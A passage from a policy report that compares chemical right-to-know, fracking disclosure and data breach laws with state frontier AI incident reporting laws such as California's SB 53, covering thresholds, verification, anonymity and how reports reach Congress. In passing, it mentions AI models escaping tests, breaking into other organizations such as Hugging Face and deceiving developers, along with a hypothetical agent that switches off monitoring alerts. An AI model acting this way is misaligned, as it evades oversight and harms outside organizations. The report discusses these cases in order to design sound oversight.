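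The federal law has some direct links to the state laws that preceded it. Frank Lautenberg, who wrote the legislation behind the inventory, was a senator from New Jersey. The New Jersey Division of Fire Safety's *Fire Service Reference Booklet 2* calls the federal law "strongly linked" to the state's. The federal act also let the EPA collect data from states that already tracked chemicals through factories, for a study of whether such tracking would make release reports more accurate.

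None of this shows that anyone in Congress had studied results from New Jersey. The state was still building its database in 1986, so it could offer Congress a set of questions and some proof that a chemical-producing state could ask them, but very little evidence that disclosure reduced pollution. The Bhopal disaster also explains the timing of the federal law better than anything learned in New Jersey.

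### What happened after companies reported

Under the original federal rules, a manufacturing plant with at least ten full-time employees had to report on any listed chemical if it made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of it a year, or otherwise used more than 10,000 pounds. Plants report how many pounds they released into air, water and land and how many they sent elsewhere, and the EPA publishes the figures under each plant's name. The list began with about 300 chemicals and later grew to more than 600.

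Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994 and have fallen more slowly since. They were 21% lower in 2022 than in 2013, according to EPA's *Toxic chemical releases have declined 21% in 10 years* (2024). The EPA has called the program a tremendous success, but the decline in reported releases does not show that disclosure caused it.

The best-known evidence that disclosure mattered is the stock market's reaction when the inventory's data were first published in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day, relative to what the market's general movement would have predicted. It also found that journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution.

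Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found a flaw in such studies. Every company's figures came out on the same day, so any other bad news that day could have pushed many share prices down together. Suppose *n* companies have abnormal returns with the same variance σ², and each pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

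(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

With 100 companies and a correlation of only 0.1, the bracket equals 10.9, so the true standard error is about 3.3 times what a researcher would calculate by assuming the companies are independent. A result that seemed to be three standard errors from zero would be less than one standard error from zero. When Bui corrected for the common date among petroleum companies, the fall in their share prices was no longer significant. This makes Hamilton's result for other industries much less certain, but doesn't overturn it.

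Bui mainly studied petroleum refineries, which had reported some of the largest reductions. The reductions were real and did not come from switching to unlisted chemicals. However, the refineries' toxic emissions fell along with ordinary air pollutants that the government already regulated, and Bui concluded that much of the improvement was a byproduct of those older rules. Refineries also released less toxic pollution per unit of output in states with specific goals for reducing it. Bui thinks disclosure most probably worked through state and local governments, which used the data to regulate more strictly.

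Other evidence is more consistent with public pressure having an effect. In the EPA workshop volume, Michael Kraft, Troy Abel and Mark Stephan compared states using reports from 11,353 facilities between 1991 and 1997. States with more members of conservation groups had a higher ratio of facilities that cut their releases to facilities that increased them, though these states may differ in many other ways.

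How disclosure works matters for AI because SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so investors, journalists and neighbors can't react to them. If disclosure works mainly by embarrassing companies, California's incident reports will change very little. If Bui is right that it works through officials, confidentiality does less damage, provided the officials have the staff and powers to act on what they read.

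The inventory reports releases in pounds, so anyone can add them up. AI safety frameworks have no common unit that would allow this. But total pounds can be a poor measure of harm, because a few pounds of a very poisonous chemical may be worse than a ton of a mild one, and a release in Manhattan affects more people than the same release in rural Oklahoma. The EPA could later build a model that adjusts for toxicity and exposure because each report named the chemical and the plant.

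Counting AI incidents would have the same weakness as counting pounds of chemicals, since a mass break-in and a single misfiled form could each count as one. A state could decide later how to weight incidents if it collected the right facts now, such as how many outside systems a model reached and how long the developer took to notice. The plain-language descriptions on California's form would be hard to add up or weight later.

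### Plants that fall below the threshold

A plant has to report its releases only if it *uses* enough of a chemical, which creates a gap. Suppose two plants clean their machinery with the same solvent, and each cuts both its use and its releases by 10%.

| | Year 1: pounds used | Year 1: pounds released | Year 2: pounds used | Year 2: pounds released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 40,000 | 8,000 | 36,000 | 7,200 |
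| Plant B | 11,000 | 4,000 | 9,900 | 3,600 |
| **Actual total released** | | **12,000** | | **10,800** |
| **Reported total released** | | **12,000** | | **7,200** |

In year 2, Plant B uses less than 10,000 pounds and stops reporting. Actual releases fall by 10%, but reported releases fall by 40%. Three-quarters of the reported decline (3,600 of 4,800 pounds) comes from Plant B dropping below the reporting threshold. Anyone who treats missing reports as zeros will also conclude that Plant B has eliminated its pollution.

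The federal data don't show how much of a chemical a plant uses or why a plant has stopped reporting. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires plants to report how much of a chemical they use as well as how much they release, and the state's form has an optional question for plants that have stopped reporting a chemical.

In *What do we really know?*, Bennear (2008) used these answers to estimate the size of the gap. The method appears in an earlier version of the paper, in the EPA workshop volume. Between 1990 and 1999, plants stopped reporting a chemical from one year to the next in 3,758 cases. They gave a reason in about a third of these cases, and two-thirds of those reasons were that the plant still used the chemical but had fallen below the reporting threshold.

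For plants that gave no explanation, Bennear predicted the reason from how close their use had been to the threshold, how much they had released, their industry and the year. The missing releases were still unknown, so Bennear tried three assumptions about them:

- **They fell to zero.** This is what people implicitly assume when they add up the published data. On-site releases in Massachusetts then fell by 76% from 1990 to 1999.
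- **They stayed at the last reported level forever.** The decline was then only 43%.
- **They kept shrinking at the average rate for plants that still reported.** The decline was then 68%.

The threshold could therefore account for at most about 40% of the reported improvement, though this limit depends heavily on the predictions. When Bennear counted only plants that had said they were below the threshold, the limit fell to about 17% for on-site releases between 1991 and 1999. Pollution in Massachusetts fell under every assumption, but nobody can say exactly how much.

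Comparisons between plants were less reliable. Bennear sorted plants into four groups by their releases and found that up to 45% could be in the wrong group. The errors were worst in the apparently cleanest group, where as many as 66% of plants might have been misclassified. Plants in the dirtiest group were much more likely to be classified correctly. The data were therefore fairly good for identifying bad performers but poor for deciding which plants to reward.

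The federal government can test a reporting threshold by lowering it, as the EPA did in 2001 when it cut the threshold for lead to 100 pounds. The number of facilities reporting lead rose from 1,997 to 8,444, and reported releases rose from 374 million to 443 million pounds. Facilities that had not reported lead the year before accounted for only 33.5 million pounds, or about 8% of the new total. The EPA estimated that the lower threshold would cost companies $80 million in its first year.

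The old reporting threshold for lead missed most of the facilities but relatively little of the pollution. AI incidents are probably different, because a chemical leak matters roughly in proportion to its size, while a model's harmless escape from a test can be an early warning of a very serious one. A threshold that excludes incidents with little harm may therefore miss a much larger share of the information officials need.

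AI developers could also drop below the thresholds that determine who has to report. If a developer learned to train an equally capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the model would fall outside SB 53 without being any safer. Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. Massachusetts offers a simpler partial fix, which is to ask any company that stops reporting to explain why.

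Bennear presented the Massachusetts findings at an EPA workshop in April 2004, where John Dombrowski, a senior official in the inventory program, praised the work. He said that colleagues considering ways to reduce the burden on companies, including higher thresholds, should read it. But he said "that's not going to happen" about lowering the thresholds generally or adding the Massachusetts question to the federal form.

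GAO's *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities* describes how the EPA let more facilities file a short form without detailed figures in December 2006. A state had produced useful evidence about the federal program, and it had reached the right office, but concerns about paperwork outweighed it. Congress reversed the change in 2009.

### Checking what companies report

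Thresholds affect which plants report, and the figures they report can be wrong. Plants may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and Bui notes that for years the government offered little assurance of the data's quality. When Minnesota looked for companies that had failed to report, it found many, though they tended to be small polluters.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with concentrations measured by EPA pollution monitors. Large drops in reported emissions did not always match the drops in measured concentrations.

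De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at first digits. In many natural sets of numbers, the digit *d* comes first with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), a pattern called Benford's law. About 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. If the monitor readings for a chemical follow a pattern like this, honest reports about it probably should too. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not fit, so De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two chemicals. But the test can't distinguish deliberate understatement from careless rounding, and later analysis found that the inventory as a whole does fit Benford's law.

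Errors can also make a company look worse than it is. ProPublica reporters once found what appeared to be dangerous emissions that regulators had ignored, then discovered that the figures were false.

The EPA now compares the inventory with other records. If a plant reports releasing a chemical into the air to another program but reports none to the inventory, the EPA contacts the plant. It also compares the inventory with the discharge reports that water permits require. These checks cost much less than inspections, but they can't catch a company that gives every program the same wrong number.

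AI has no equivalent of a pollution monitoring network, but the records of organizations that a model breaks into, such as Hugging Face, can serve a similar purpose. California could use its existing channel for public reports to collect victims' accounts in a standard form and compare them with developers' reports. This would work best for intrusions and would not reveal cases where a model disabled monitoring inside the company that developed it.

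### Proposition 65

In November 1986, weeks after Reagan signed the federal act, California voters approved a very different kind of disclosure law. Proposition 65 requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before knowingly exposing them to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. (It also bans discharging those chemicals into sources of drinking water.)

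A warning goes to the person at risk, often on a label or a sign. It can help someone choose a product, but the business doesn't have to disclose how much of the chemical is present, and nobody can add up warnings to see whether exposure is falling. A business that is unsure whether it needs a warning also has a strong reason to post one, because a sign costs little compared with the lawsuit it could face without one. Warnings then appear on so many products and buildings that people learn little from any of them.

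Private enforcement makes the threat of a lawsuit credible. Anyone may sue if public prosecutors do not act within 60 days of receiving notice of a violation. Penalties can reach $2,500 a day for each violation, and the plaintiff keeps a quarter of the penalty. Adding private lawsuits to the Attorney General's powers under SB 53 would bring more scrutiny of AI developers, but it would probably make safety frameworks vaguer, because developers could be sued over each precise promise.

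Proposition 65 is more useful as a model for handling uncertainty. A business must warn people about exposure to a carcinogen unless it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk, which the state's rules define as no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. SB 53 does the opposite for deception by a model, which a developer must report only if it "demonstrates" increased catastrophic risk. A law that copied Proposition 65 would require the developer to report the deception unless it could show that the risk had not increased. Officials would receive more false alarms, but developers could no longer avoid reporting by failing to investigate.

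### Fracking and trade secrets

State laws on hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, provide the best evidence that disclosure alone can reduce harm. Drillers inject fluid deep underground to release oil and gas, and much of the fluid returns to the surface as salty wastewater. Congress exempted most fracking from federal drinking water rules on underground injection in 2005, so drillers had no federal duty to disclose their chemicals. Between 2010 and 2015, a series of states required drillers to report each well's location, operator and chemicals. Most of the reports go to FracFocus, a public website.

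Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2021) found in *Large-sample evidence on the impact of unconventional oil and gas development* that new fracked wells slightly raised the salt content of nearby rivers and streams. Their later paper, *Internalizing Externalities* (2025), measured the effect of disclosure rather than drilling.

One study used 325,351 water readings taken from 2,209 watersheds in 16 states between 2006 and 2019. Because the states' disclosure laws took effect at different times, the study could test whether salt levels changed more in watersheds with fracked wells than in nearby watersheds without them after each law began. It tracked barium, strontium, chloride and bromide, which are common in fracking wastewater.

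Concentrations fell by 9% to 14% after disclosure became mandatory, although the fall in bromide was generally not statistically significant. The temporary rise that usually occurs three to six months after drilling starts shrank by 22%. Spills and leaks also became less common. Watersheds with only conventional drilling, which the laws did not cover, showed no significant improvement. Controlling for other fracking rules did not change the result.

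This is much stronger evidence than the Toxics Release Inventory can provide, because it includes readings from before the laws and comes from water monitoring stations rather than the drillers. The states chose when to act, so some other change could still have played a part, but Bonetti and colleagues tested for several such changes and found the timing of the laws plausibly unrelated to water quality.

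They attribute the improvement to public pressure. News coverage, protests and the number of volunteers at local anti-fracking groups increased after the laws took effect, and water quality improved more in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group. Drillers mostly improved their handling of the wastewater coming out of wells, which was the main source of pollution, even though the laws covered only the chemicals going in. Knowing who was drilling where may have mattered more than knowing which chemicals they used.

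Safety frameworks might work similarly, by giving outsiders such as the Midas Project a reason to watch a developer. The state's anonymized incident summaries probably won't have this effect, because they won't name the developer.

The fracking laws also show how use of an exemption can grow. Every state in the study let companies withhold the names of chemicals as trade secrets. Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?* reports that two Harvard researchers examined more than 96,000 disclosure forms and found that the share withholding at least one chemical's identity rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% by 2022. If California counted developers' trade-secret redactions under SB 53 every year, it could at least see such a trend early.

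Colorado adopted a better approach in 2022. Drillers report the trade names and quantities of the products they use at each well. The state regulator matches those products with ingredient lists it already holds and publishes the ingredients for the well, according to a New Mexico Legislature document. The public learns which chemicals went underground, but not necessarily the recipe for any product. Companies must also send their disclosures to people within half a mile, according to the Colorado Energy and Carbon Management Commission's *2025 Annual Report of Chemical Disclosures* (2025). Oldham (2025), in *Oil and Gas Companies in Colorado Used Banned Toxic Chemicals, Part Two*, used the resulting database to investigate what companies had put into their wells.

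An AI agency could divide the information in a similar way. Developers would give it the technical details of an incident, and it would publish the facts that reveal no secrets, such as the kind of safeguard that failed and whether anyone outside the company was affected. Cal OES's combined annual summaries could leave out the details that other developers and Congress need. An AI agency would have to be more careful than Colorado, though, because describing a model's weakness may help someone exploit it.

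### The 2016 chemical reform

Congress did not preempt state right-to-know laws when it created the inventory, except to keep certain safety data sheets uniform. By 2004, about 35 states had expanded right-to-know laws of their own, according to Bui. Congress gave states less room to restrict chemicals when it rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal law on chemicals in commerce, in 2016. By then, several states had restricted substances such as flame retardants, and manufacturers had come to want uniform rules.

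Under the reform, a state generally may not restrict a chemical once the EPA has found that it poses no unreasonable risk or has issued a final rule to control its risks. This applies only to the uses and hazards the EPA considered. States also may not impose *new* restrictions on a high-priority chemical while the EPA is evaluating it, which can take up to three and a half years. The pause ends if the EPA misses its deadline.

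The pause stops states from trying new restrictions just when federal officials are deciding what to do, which is a drawback for anyone who values state experiments. Its defenders can reply that companies should not have to redesign a product for one state when a national decision is near. The deadline at least keeps the EPA from blocking the states forever by never finishing.

The reform still lets states impose reporting and monitoring duties that federal law does not. It also protects actions under state laws that were in force in August 2003, including Proposition 65 and the Massachusetts act.

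That division would suit frontier AI fairly well. Congress could set national rules for how developers build and secure their models, and states could keep asking for information that the federal government does not collect. The draft Great American AI Act would instead take over the states' transparency laws. Even if Congress copied the chemical exception, companies and states could dispute what it covers. If federal law required reports of incidents that injure people and a state also asked about harmless escapes, a developer could argue that the state was rewriting the federal definition. The state could answer that it was asking for something new. Congress would need to settle the question in the statute, or companies and states could spend years in court while the reports went uncollected.

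## Data breach notices and state privacy laws

Congress created the chemical inventory within a few years of the first state right-to-know laws. It has never passed a comparable general disclosure law for personal data, although every state now requires companies to tell people when their information is stolen. Researchers have measured the effects of these breach notification laws since at least 2008, so the laws show what can happen when states do produce evidence.

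### California's law and the ChoicePoint case

California passed the first breach notification law in 2002, and it took effect in 2003. It requires businesses and state agencies to notify Californians when an unauthorized person has probably acquired their personal data, such as a name and a credit card or driver's license number. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) explains that the duty depends on where the consumer lives. For example, an Oregon retailer that loses data on Californians has to notify them.

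In early 2005 ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that sold personal records to more than 50,000 businesses, disclosed that criminals posing as legitimate customers had obtained data from it. ChoicePoint first notified only about 35,000 Californians, because no other state required it to notify anyone. Within days it agreed to write to 110,000 people elsewhere. Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005) attributes the change to pressure from the attorneys general of 19 states. In AP's *ChoicePoint Struck by ID Theft Crime Ring* (2005), the company instead said investigators had told it the fraud ring seemed to be national.

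The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later said that more than 163,000 people were affected. It alleged that ChoicePoint had failed to tighten its checks even after subpoenas alerted it to fraud going back to 2001. ChoicePoint paid a $10 million penalty, then the largest civil penalty in the agency's history, and $5 million for consumers. It also had to undergo an independent audit every two years until 2026. The head of California's privacy office told Pew that without the state's law, "they wouldn't necessarily have been telling anybody."

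California's disclosure rule exposed a national problem because the letters went to the public. If California had required only a confidential report to a state agency, as it does for AI incidents, officials in other states would have had much less reason to ask about their own residents.

By April 2005, 26 states were considering breach notification bills. According to Romanosky and colleagues, 28 states had laws in force by the end of 2006 and 45 by the end of 2009. Alabama and South Dakota became the last states to adopt such laws in 2018. Most of these states acted before anyone had measured whether the laws reduced identity theft. They had learned from the ChoicePoint breach only that a notification law could bring a breach to light.

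The trigger in California's law is fairly easy to apply because it depends on whether someone acquired the data. Some other states require notice only if the breach is likely to harm people. An early federal bill would have required it only if there was a "significant risk" of identity theft. TeachPrivacy, a privacy law site, objected that most companies with breaches in 2005 had insisted the risk was minimal, and that any company giving notice under the bill would be admitting that the risk was significant. A developer that reported deception by a model under the AI laws would be making a similar admission.

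### Measuring the effect on identity theft

As with the fracking laws, states acted in different years, so researchers could compare early adopters with later ones. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari 2024) illustrates the method with Colorado, whose law dates from 2006, and New Mexico, which had none until 2017. Between 2006 and 2007, identity theft reports fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people in Colorado and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico. If Colorado would otherwise have followed New Mexico's trend, its law prevented 8 reports per 100,000 people, the sum of Colorado's 3.5 drop and New Mexico's 4.5 rise.

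Two states prove very little, so Romanosky and colleagues applied the same idea to all 50. They used complaints to the FTC in 16 half-year periods from 2002 to 2009, which gave them 800 observations. In simplified form, their main model is

ln(*T*) = β*L* + state effect + period effect + controls + error,

where *T* is the number of identity theft reports in a state during a half-year, and *L* is 1 if the state had a breach law in force and 0 if it did not. The state effect absorbs lasting differences between states, and the period effect absorbs changes that affected the whole country. The controls include income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. What remains, β, is approximately the proportional change in identity theft associated with having a law.

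The published estimate was that breach notice laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%. A working version put the reduction at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. An earlier draft, which used data only through 2007, found a reduction of 2%, as Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. The laws probably helped a little, but the size of the effect was quite uncertain.

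Romanosky and colleagues counted identity thefts instead of breaches because companies had rarely disclosed breaches before the laws required it. The number of known breaches would therefore rise after a law passed, even if the real number fell. The identity theft counts came from complaints that victims had been filing with the FTC since before the first state law. No comparable long-running record exists for AI incidents.

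States might also have passed laws because identity theft was rising, which would have distorted the comparison. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft acted sooner. Bills took from about two and a half months to thirty months to go from filing to taking effect, often for reasons that had little to do with crime, which helps researchers compare states. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced California's bill, attributed its passage partly to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures".

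A more serious doubt is whether the estimated effect is too large. Romanosky and colleagues describe it as a fall in identity theft *caused by breaches*, but their model measures all reported identity theft. They cite a figure of at most 35% for the share of known thefts that came from corporate breaches. If the laws affected only those thefts, they would have to fall by at least 17% to produce a 6.1% fall in the total (6.1 ÷ 35). Notices alone seem unlikely to have done this. Fewer than 10% of the people ChoicePoint notified took up its offer of free credit monitoring, and in one survey 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach notices. Either companies improved their security considerably or the estimate is too high.

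### What later studies found

Kesari used about twenty years of FTC data to study which parts of the laws reduced identity theft. For each state that adopted a provision, he built a "synthetic" version from other states, weighted so that their combined identity theft rate closely matched the real state's before the change. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rates afterward. A state's first breach law reduced identity theft by an estimated 5.6%, close to the result Romanosky and colleagues had published.

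The individual provisions varied more. Kesari also compares his results with those of an earlier study by Richard Sullivan and Jesse Leigh Maniff, which examined many of the same provisions using data up to 2015.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports (Kesari) | Direction in Sullivan and Maniff |
|---|---|---|
| Covers encrypted data if the thief can decrypt it | −11.5% | Up |
| Company must notify a state regulator | −9.6% | Down |
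| Deadline for notifying consumers | −9.3% | Up |
| Company must notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% | Down |
| Consumers may sue | −3.4% | Down |
| No exemption for breaches the company considers low-risk | +4.9% | Down |

The studies disagree on half of the provisions. Their agreement on regulators is encouraging for the AI laws, which also send reports to a state office. But breach notices went to the public as well as to regulators, and the public notices may have caused some of the effect.

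The result in the last row complicates the case for a low reporting threshold. Too many notices, like too many Proposition 65 warnings, may lead consumers to ignore the important ones. They may also prompt people to report thefts that they otherwise wouldn't have, although Kesari sees little evidence of that. A trained official should handle minor reports better than a consumer who receives many notices, so the result is a weak argument against requiring developers to report near misses.

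In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) used a nonprofit's list of breaches from 2005 to 2019 and found that the laws reduced neither the number of breaches nor the number of records exposed. Like Romanosky and colleagues, they found less identity theft between 2005 and 2010, but they found no significant change over the full fifteen years. The identity theft result seriously challenges the optimistic studies, but the breach result is weaker because companies disclosing more of their breaches could hide a fall in the actual number.

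Lawmakers had also hoped that customers would punish careless companies. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested this with the 2014 breach at the home improvement chain Home Depot, in which hackers stole 56 million card numbers. It compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with 114 that did not. Only customers of the first group could easily switch, but sales at those stores did not fall relative to the second group.

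The sales figures are too noisy to rule out a relative drop of around 15%. The data on store visits are more precise and make a relative drop of more than about 5% unlikely. Neither comparison would detect a drop if customers avoided every Home Depot equally. Still, if shoppers barely react when a store loses their own card numbers, AI companies probably have little to fear from customers over a break-in at another company.

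This research is far better than any the frontier AI laws are likely to produce soon, because those laws lack a comparison group. Even so, experts still disagree about what Congress should do. Vaaler and Greenwood propose a national breach law, with an expert body that sets technical standards and publishes data in an accessible form. Kesari wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states go further, because some of the most effective provisions came from states amending their own laws. He adds that a federal law copying the basic duty to notify would achieve little, since every state already imposes that duty.

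### What Congress borrowed

Congress adopted breach notification for particular industries. In February 2009, when 42 states already had laws, it required hospitals, health insurers and similar organizations to notify patients of breaches. Kesari says the few federal provisions largely mimic the state ones. Congress had poor evidence in 2009, since the best-known estimate was still the 2% in the early draft by Romanosky and colleagues. Congress copied a kind of law that most states had found workable, but it did not know how well such laws protected people.

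The health rule created a national public database, which most state laws had lacked. The Department of Health and Human Services lists every reported breach that affects 500 or more people. Each entry names the organization and gives the number of people affected, the type of breach (such as hacking or theft), and where the data were kept. Anyone can count these breaches by cause or check whether one company appears repeatedly. The list omits smaller breaches, and a rising count may reflect better detection rather than worse security. Even so, Congress would learn much more from a similar database of AI incidents than from an anonymized annual total.

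A 2022 federal law extended incident reporting to critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Companies must report to federal officials within 72 hours, the same deadline New York and Illinois set for AI incidents. Kesari points out that this law mainly concerns national security, whereas the state breach laws protect consumers. That may make it a closer federal model for frontier AI than the consumer notices.

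Congress also took up the credit freeze, which stops lenders from seeing a person's credit report and so makes it hard for a thief to borrow in that person's name. California passed a freeze law in 2002, and by April 2005 Louisiana, Texas and Vermont had one too. In 2017 hackers took data on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. Congress made freezes free nationwide the next year, and the breach seems to have influenced that decision more than any study did.

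Federal bills for a general breach notification law failed in 2011 and 2014. By then companies had learned to work with the state laws, and people in the few states without one often received notices of nationwide breaches anyway.

### Comprehensive privacy laws

Breach laws apply only after a breach, while the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 regulates how companies use personal data. It lets people find out what a company has collected about them, have it deleted, and stop the company from selling it. In 2020 California voters approved the California Privacy Rights Act, which added a right to correct errors and created a state agency to enforce the rules.

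Other states followed, many with a milder version based on Virginia's 2021 law. According to Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, at least nineteen states had comprehensive privacy laws by February 2025, and most of those laws also covered automated decisions about people. Twenty-two states had comprehensive privacy laws by June 2026.

Congress came closest to passing a national privacy law in 2022. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act passed a House committee by 53 votes to 2 but never reached the floor. It would have displaced most state privacy laws, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California objected that it did not guarantee the same protections as her state's laws. The bill made an exception for breach notification laws, the best-studied of the state privacy laws.

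The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 failed at an earlier stage, when the same committee canceled a vote on it in June. Preemption was again a main dispute, along with whether individuals could sue companies, but the California dispute was not the only reason the bill failed. House Republican leaders disliked it, and civil rights groups turned against it after its sponsors removed protections against discrimination.

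The latest attempt is the SECURE Data Act, a Republican proposal that had a House hearing on June 3, 2026. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that supporters promoted the bill as an American alternative to Europe's regulations. Hawaii's consumer protection office opposes it because it would cap state protections and keep the legislature from responding to new technologies, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026). In August, Congress was also considering a major rewrite of federal financial privacy law, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* (2026).

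*Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), an overview by the privacy software company Captain Compliance, counted 49 federal privacy bills by September, none of which had become a general privacy law. If Congress doesn't pass the SECURE Data Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Evidence in the privacy debate

State laws came up often at the June hearing, but mostly as a burden. According to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026), the bill's supporters argued that 22 different laws made compliance difficult. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small businesses were struggling with them, and committee chairman Brett Guthrie spoke of competing with China to innovate.

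Watts also said of the bill's approach that "the model is proven". In Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*, backers similarly described the bill as a commonsense extension of the state laws. The spread of these laws is good evidence that legislators in both parties can pass them and that companies can comply, but it is little evidence of whether people in those states have more privacy than people elsewhere. Opponents called the framework weak and said it favored companies, but they were judging the bill's text, not results in the states.

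Part of the reason is that results are hard to find. People whose credit card numbers are stolen eventually complain, and those complaints can be counted, but people may never know that a company quietly sold their data. Kesari writes that good data on privacy violations remain elusive. Congress therefore has poor evidence on comprehensive privacy, where it might act, even though it has fairly good evidence on breach notification, to which it can add little.

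Timing has also made state privacy laws harder to preempt. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that preemption tends to work best after conflicting state laws start to multiply but before they become entrenched. State privacy laws may already be entrenched. California now has an enforcement agency and millions of residents used to their privacy rights, so its members of Congress have a lot to lose from a weaker national law. State frontier AI laws are much newer, so Congress could replace them more easily.

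Anyone defending the AI laws by their results is also at a disadvantage, because showing that a state law works takes far longer than objecting to the cost of differing state rules. An industry group can raise that objection as soon as a second state acts, without data from either state. California's breach law had been in force for eight years when Romanosky and colleagues published their estimate, and they had 45 adopting states to study. On the same schedule, the first comparable estimate for SB 53 would appear in 2034.

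## How state evidence reaches Congress

Researchers who studied breach notification laws took their identity theft counts from the Federal Trade Commission, so the data were already in Washington. Reports of frontier AI incidents go to state offices in California, New York and Illinois. Officials there may pass the reports on, but none of the three laws requires them to or names a person or agency in Washington to receive them.

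### One report's route to Washington

Suppose that on March 1, 2027 a large developer finds that one of its AI agents has been switching off monitoring alerts, and decides this counts as a critical safety incident. The developer has 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois, and until March 16 to tell California. Cal OES must review the report, but SB 53 sets no deadline for the review.

According to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, Cal OES or the Attorney General "may transmit" incident reports to "the federal government". The statute doesn't specify which part of the federal government, so CAISI, an intelligence agency and a House committee would all seem to qualify. Officials have to choose a recipient if they want to share a report, and they can decide not to share it if they are worried about leaks.

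If nobody sends the report, Congress has to wait for the annual summary. California's would cover this incident in January 2028 at the earliest, ten months after the discovery. It would go to the state legislature and the governor, and would cover only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous summary, so a backlog would make the count too low.

Evidence could reach Congress faster through an employee. SB 53 and the Illinois law both protect safety staff who report certain dangers or violations directly to "a federal authority". Neither law defines that phrase, so a cautious lawyer might tell an employee to contact a federal agency before contacting a congressional committee.

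The three states have different rules on what officials may share.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident reports** | May go to the federal government | May go to other governmental entities | May go to the federal government |
| **Internal-use summaries** | Not on the list of documents officials may send | May go to other governmental entities | Not on the list |
| **Whistleblower reports** | May go to the federal government | No whistleblower section | Not on the list |
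| **Risks of sharing, such as leaked trade secrets** | Officials must "strongly consider" them | Officials may consider them | Officials must "strongly consider" them |
| **Annual summary goes to** | Legislature and governor | Governor, legislative leaders and two committees | Legislature and governor |

Arnold and Llerena object most to the gap in the second row. They see sharing as a return on investment, because writing the assessment accounts for most of a company's cost. If the assessment then stays with a state agency that has little authority, the public gets almost nothing for that cost.

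The gap should matter less from January 2027, when a large developer will normally owe internal-use summaries to all three states. The New York State Senate text lets New York's office share its copy, so federal officials who want these documents should probably ask New York before California. This works only if the developer sends New York as much as it sends California, and no state law requires the summaries to match.

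California says it keeps the reports secret because releasing them to the public could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident." That is a fair reason to keep them off a website, but it hardly applies to a congressional committee that can keep them confidential. Companies may have a more practical worry, which is that state exemptions from public records laws don't bind federal agencies. Once a report reaches a federal agency, the federal Freedom of Information Act applies. Its exemption for confidential business information would probably protect much of the report, but the company would be relying on the federal government, rather than the state, to defend that confidentiality.

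### Anonymity among a handful of companies

Cal OES must anonymize and aggregate the incidents in its summary. That is easy with thousands of companies and very hard with eight.

Each yes-or-no fact about an incident can at best halve the number of companies it might describe, so *n* facts can distinguish at most 2^*n* companies. A reader would need at least 14 such facts to single out any one of the 11,353 chemical facilities in the study of state differences, because 13 can distinguish only 8,192. With eight frontier developers, three facts can be enough, such as whether the model was unreleased, whether it reached another company's systems, and whether the incident happened during a hacking test. Anyone who follows the news could probably name the developer from two of these.

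Totals can also reveal information about individual companies. If the summary gives a total of three incidents and a developer reported two of them, it knows a rival reported the third. If the total is one, every other developer knows a rival had the incident, and outsiders will guess which company it was. Some will guess wrong, so anonymity can also hurt companies that had no incident.

Cal OES could protect developers by publishing only a total and a few broad categories, since the details that make an incident instructive often identify the company. But a summary such as "two incidents, both involving deception" would not help Congress decide whether developers need stronger test environments, better monitoring or more safety staff.

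SB 53 makes this harder than necessary because it has no exception for incidents that are already public. Cal OES would have to anonymize an incident in the summary even if the developer had described it at length on its own website. An exception for public incidents would not harm companies.

Another possibility is a short public summary and a fuller confidential one for lawmakers. California officials can already do something similar, since they may send individual reports to the state legislature and the federal government. A committee could use the full version to write a better law, but it couldn't quote the evidence in public, and outside experts couldn't correct its misreadings. Arnold and Llerena point out that much of the best early analysis of the Hugging Face attack came from people outside government, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors.

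They also see a use for anonymity. If companies can combine their reports and leave out names, a company that looks for problems doesn't suffer for finding them. This is a good argument for anonymous reporting of near misses, where the main aim is to learn, but it is weaker for serious incidents, where the public may reasonably want to know whose model was involved.

### Who reads the reports

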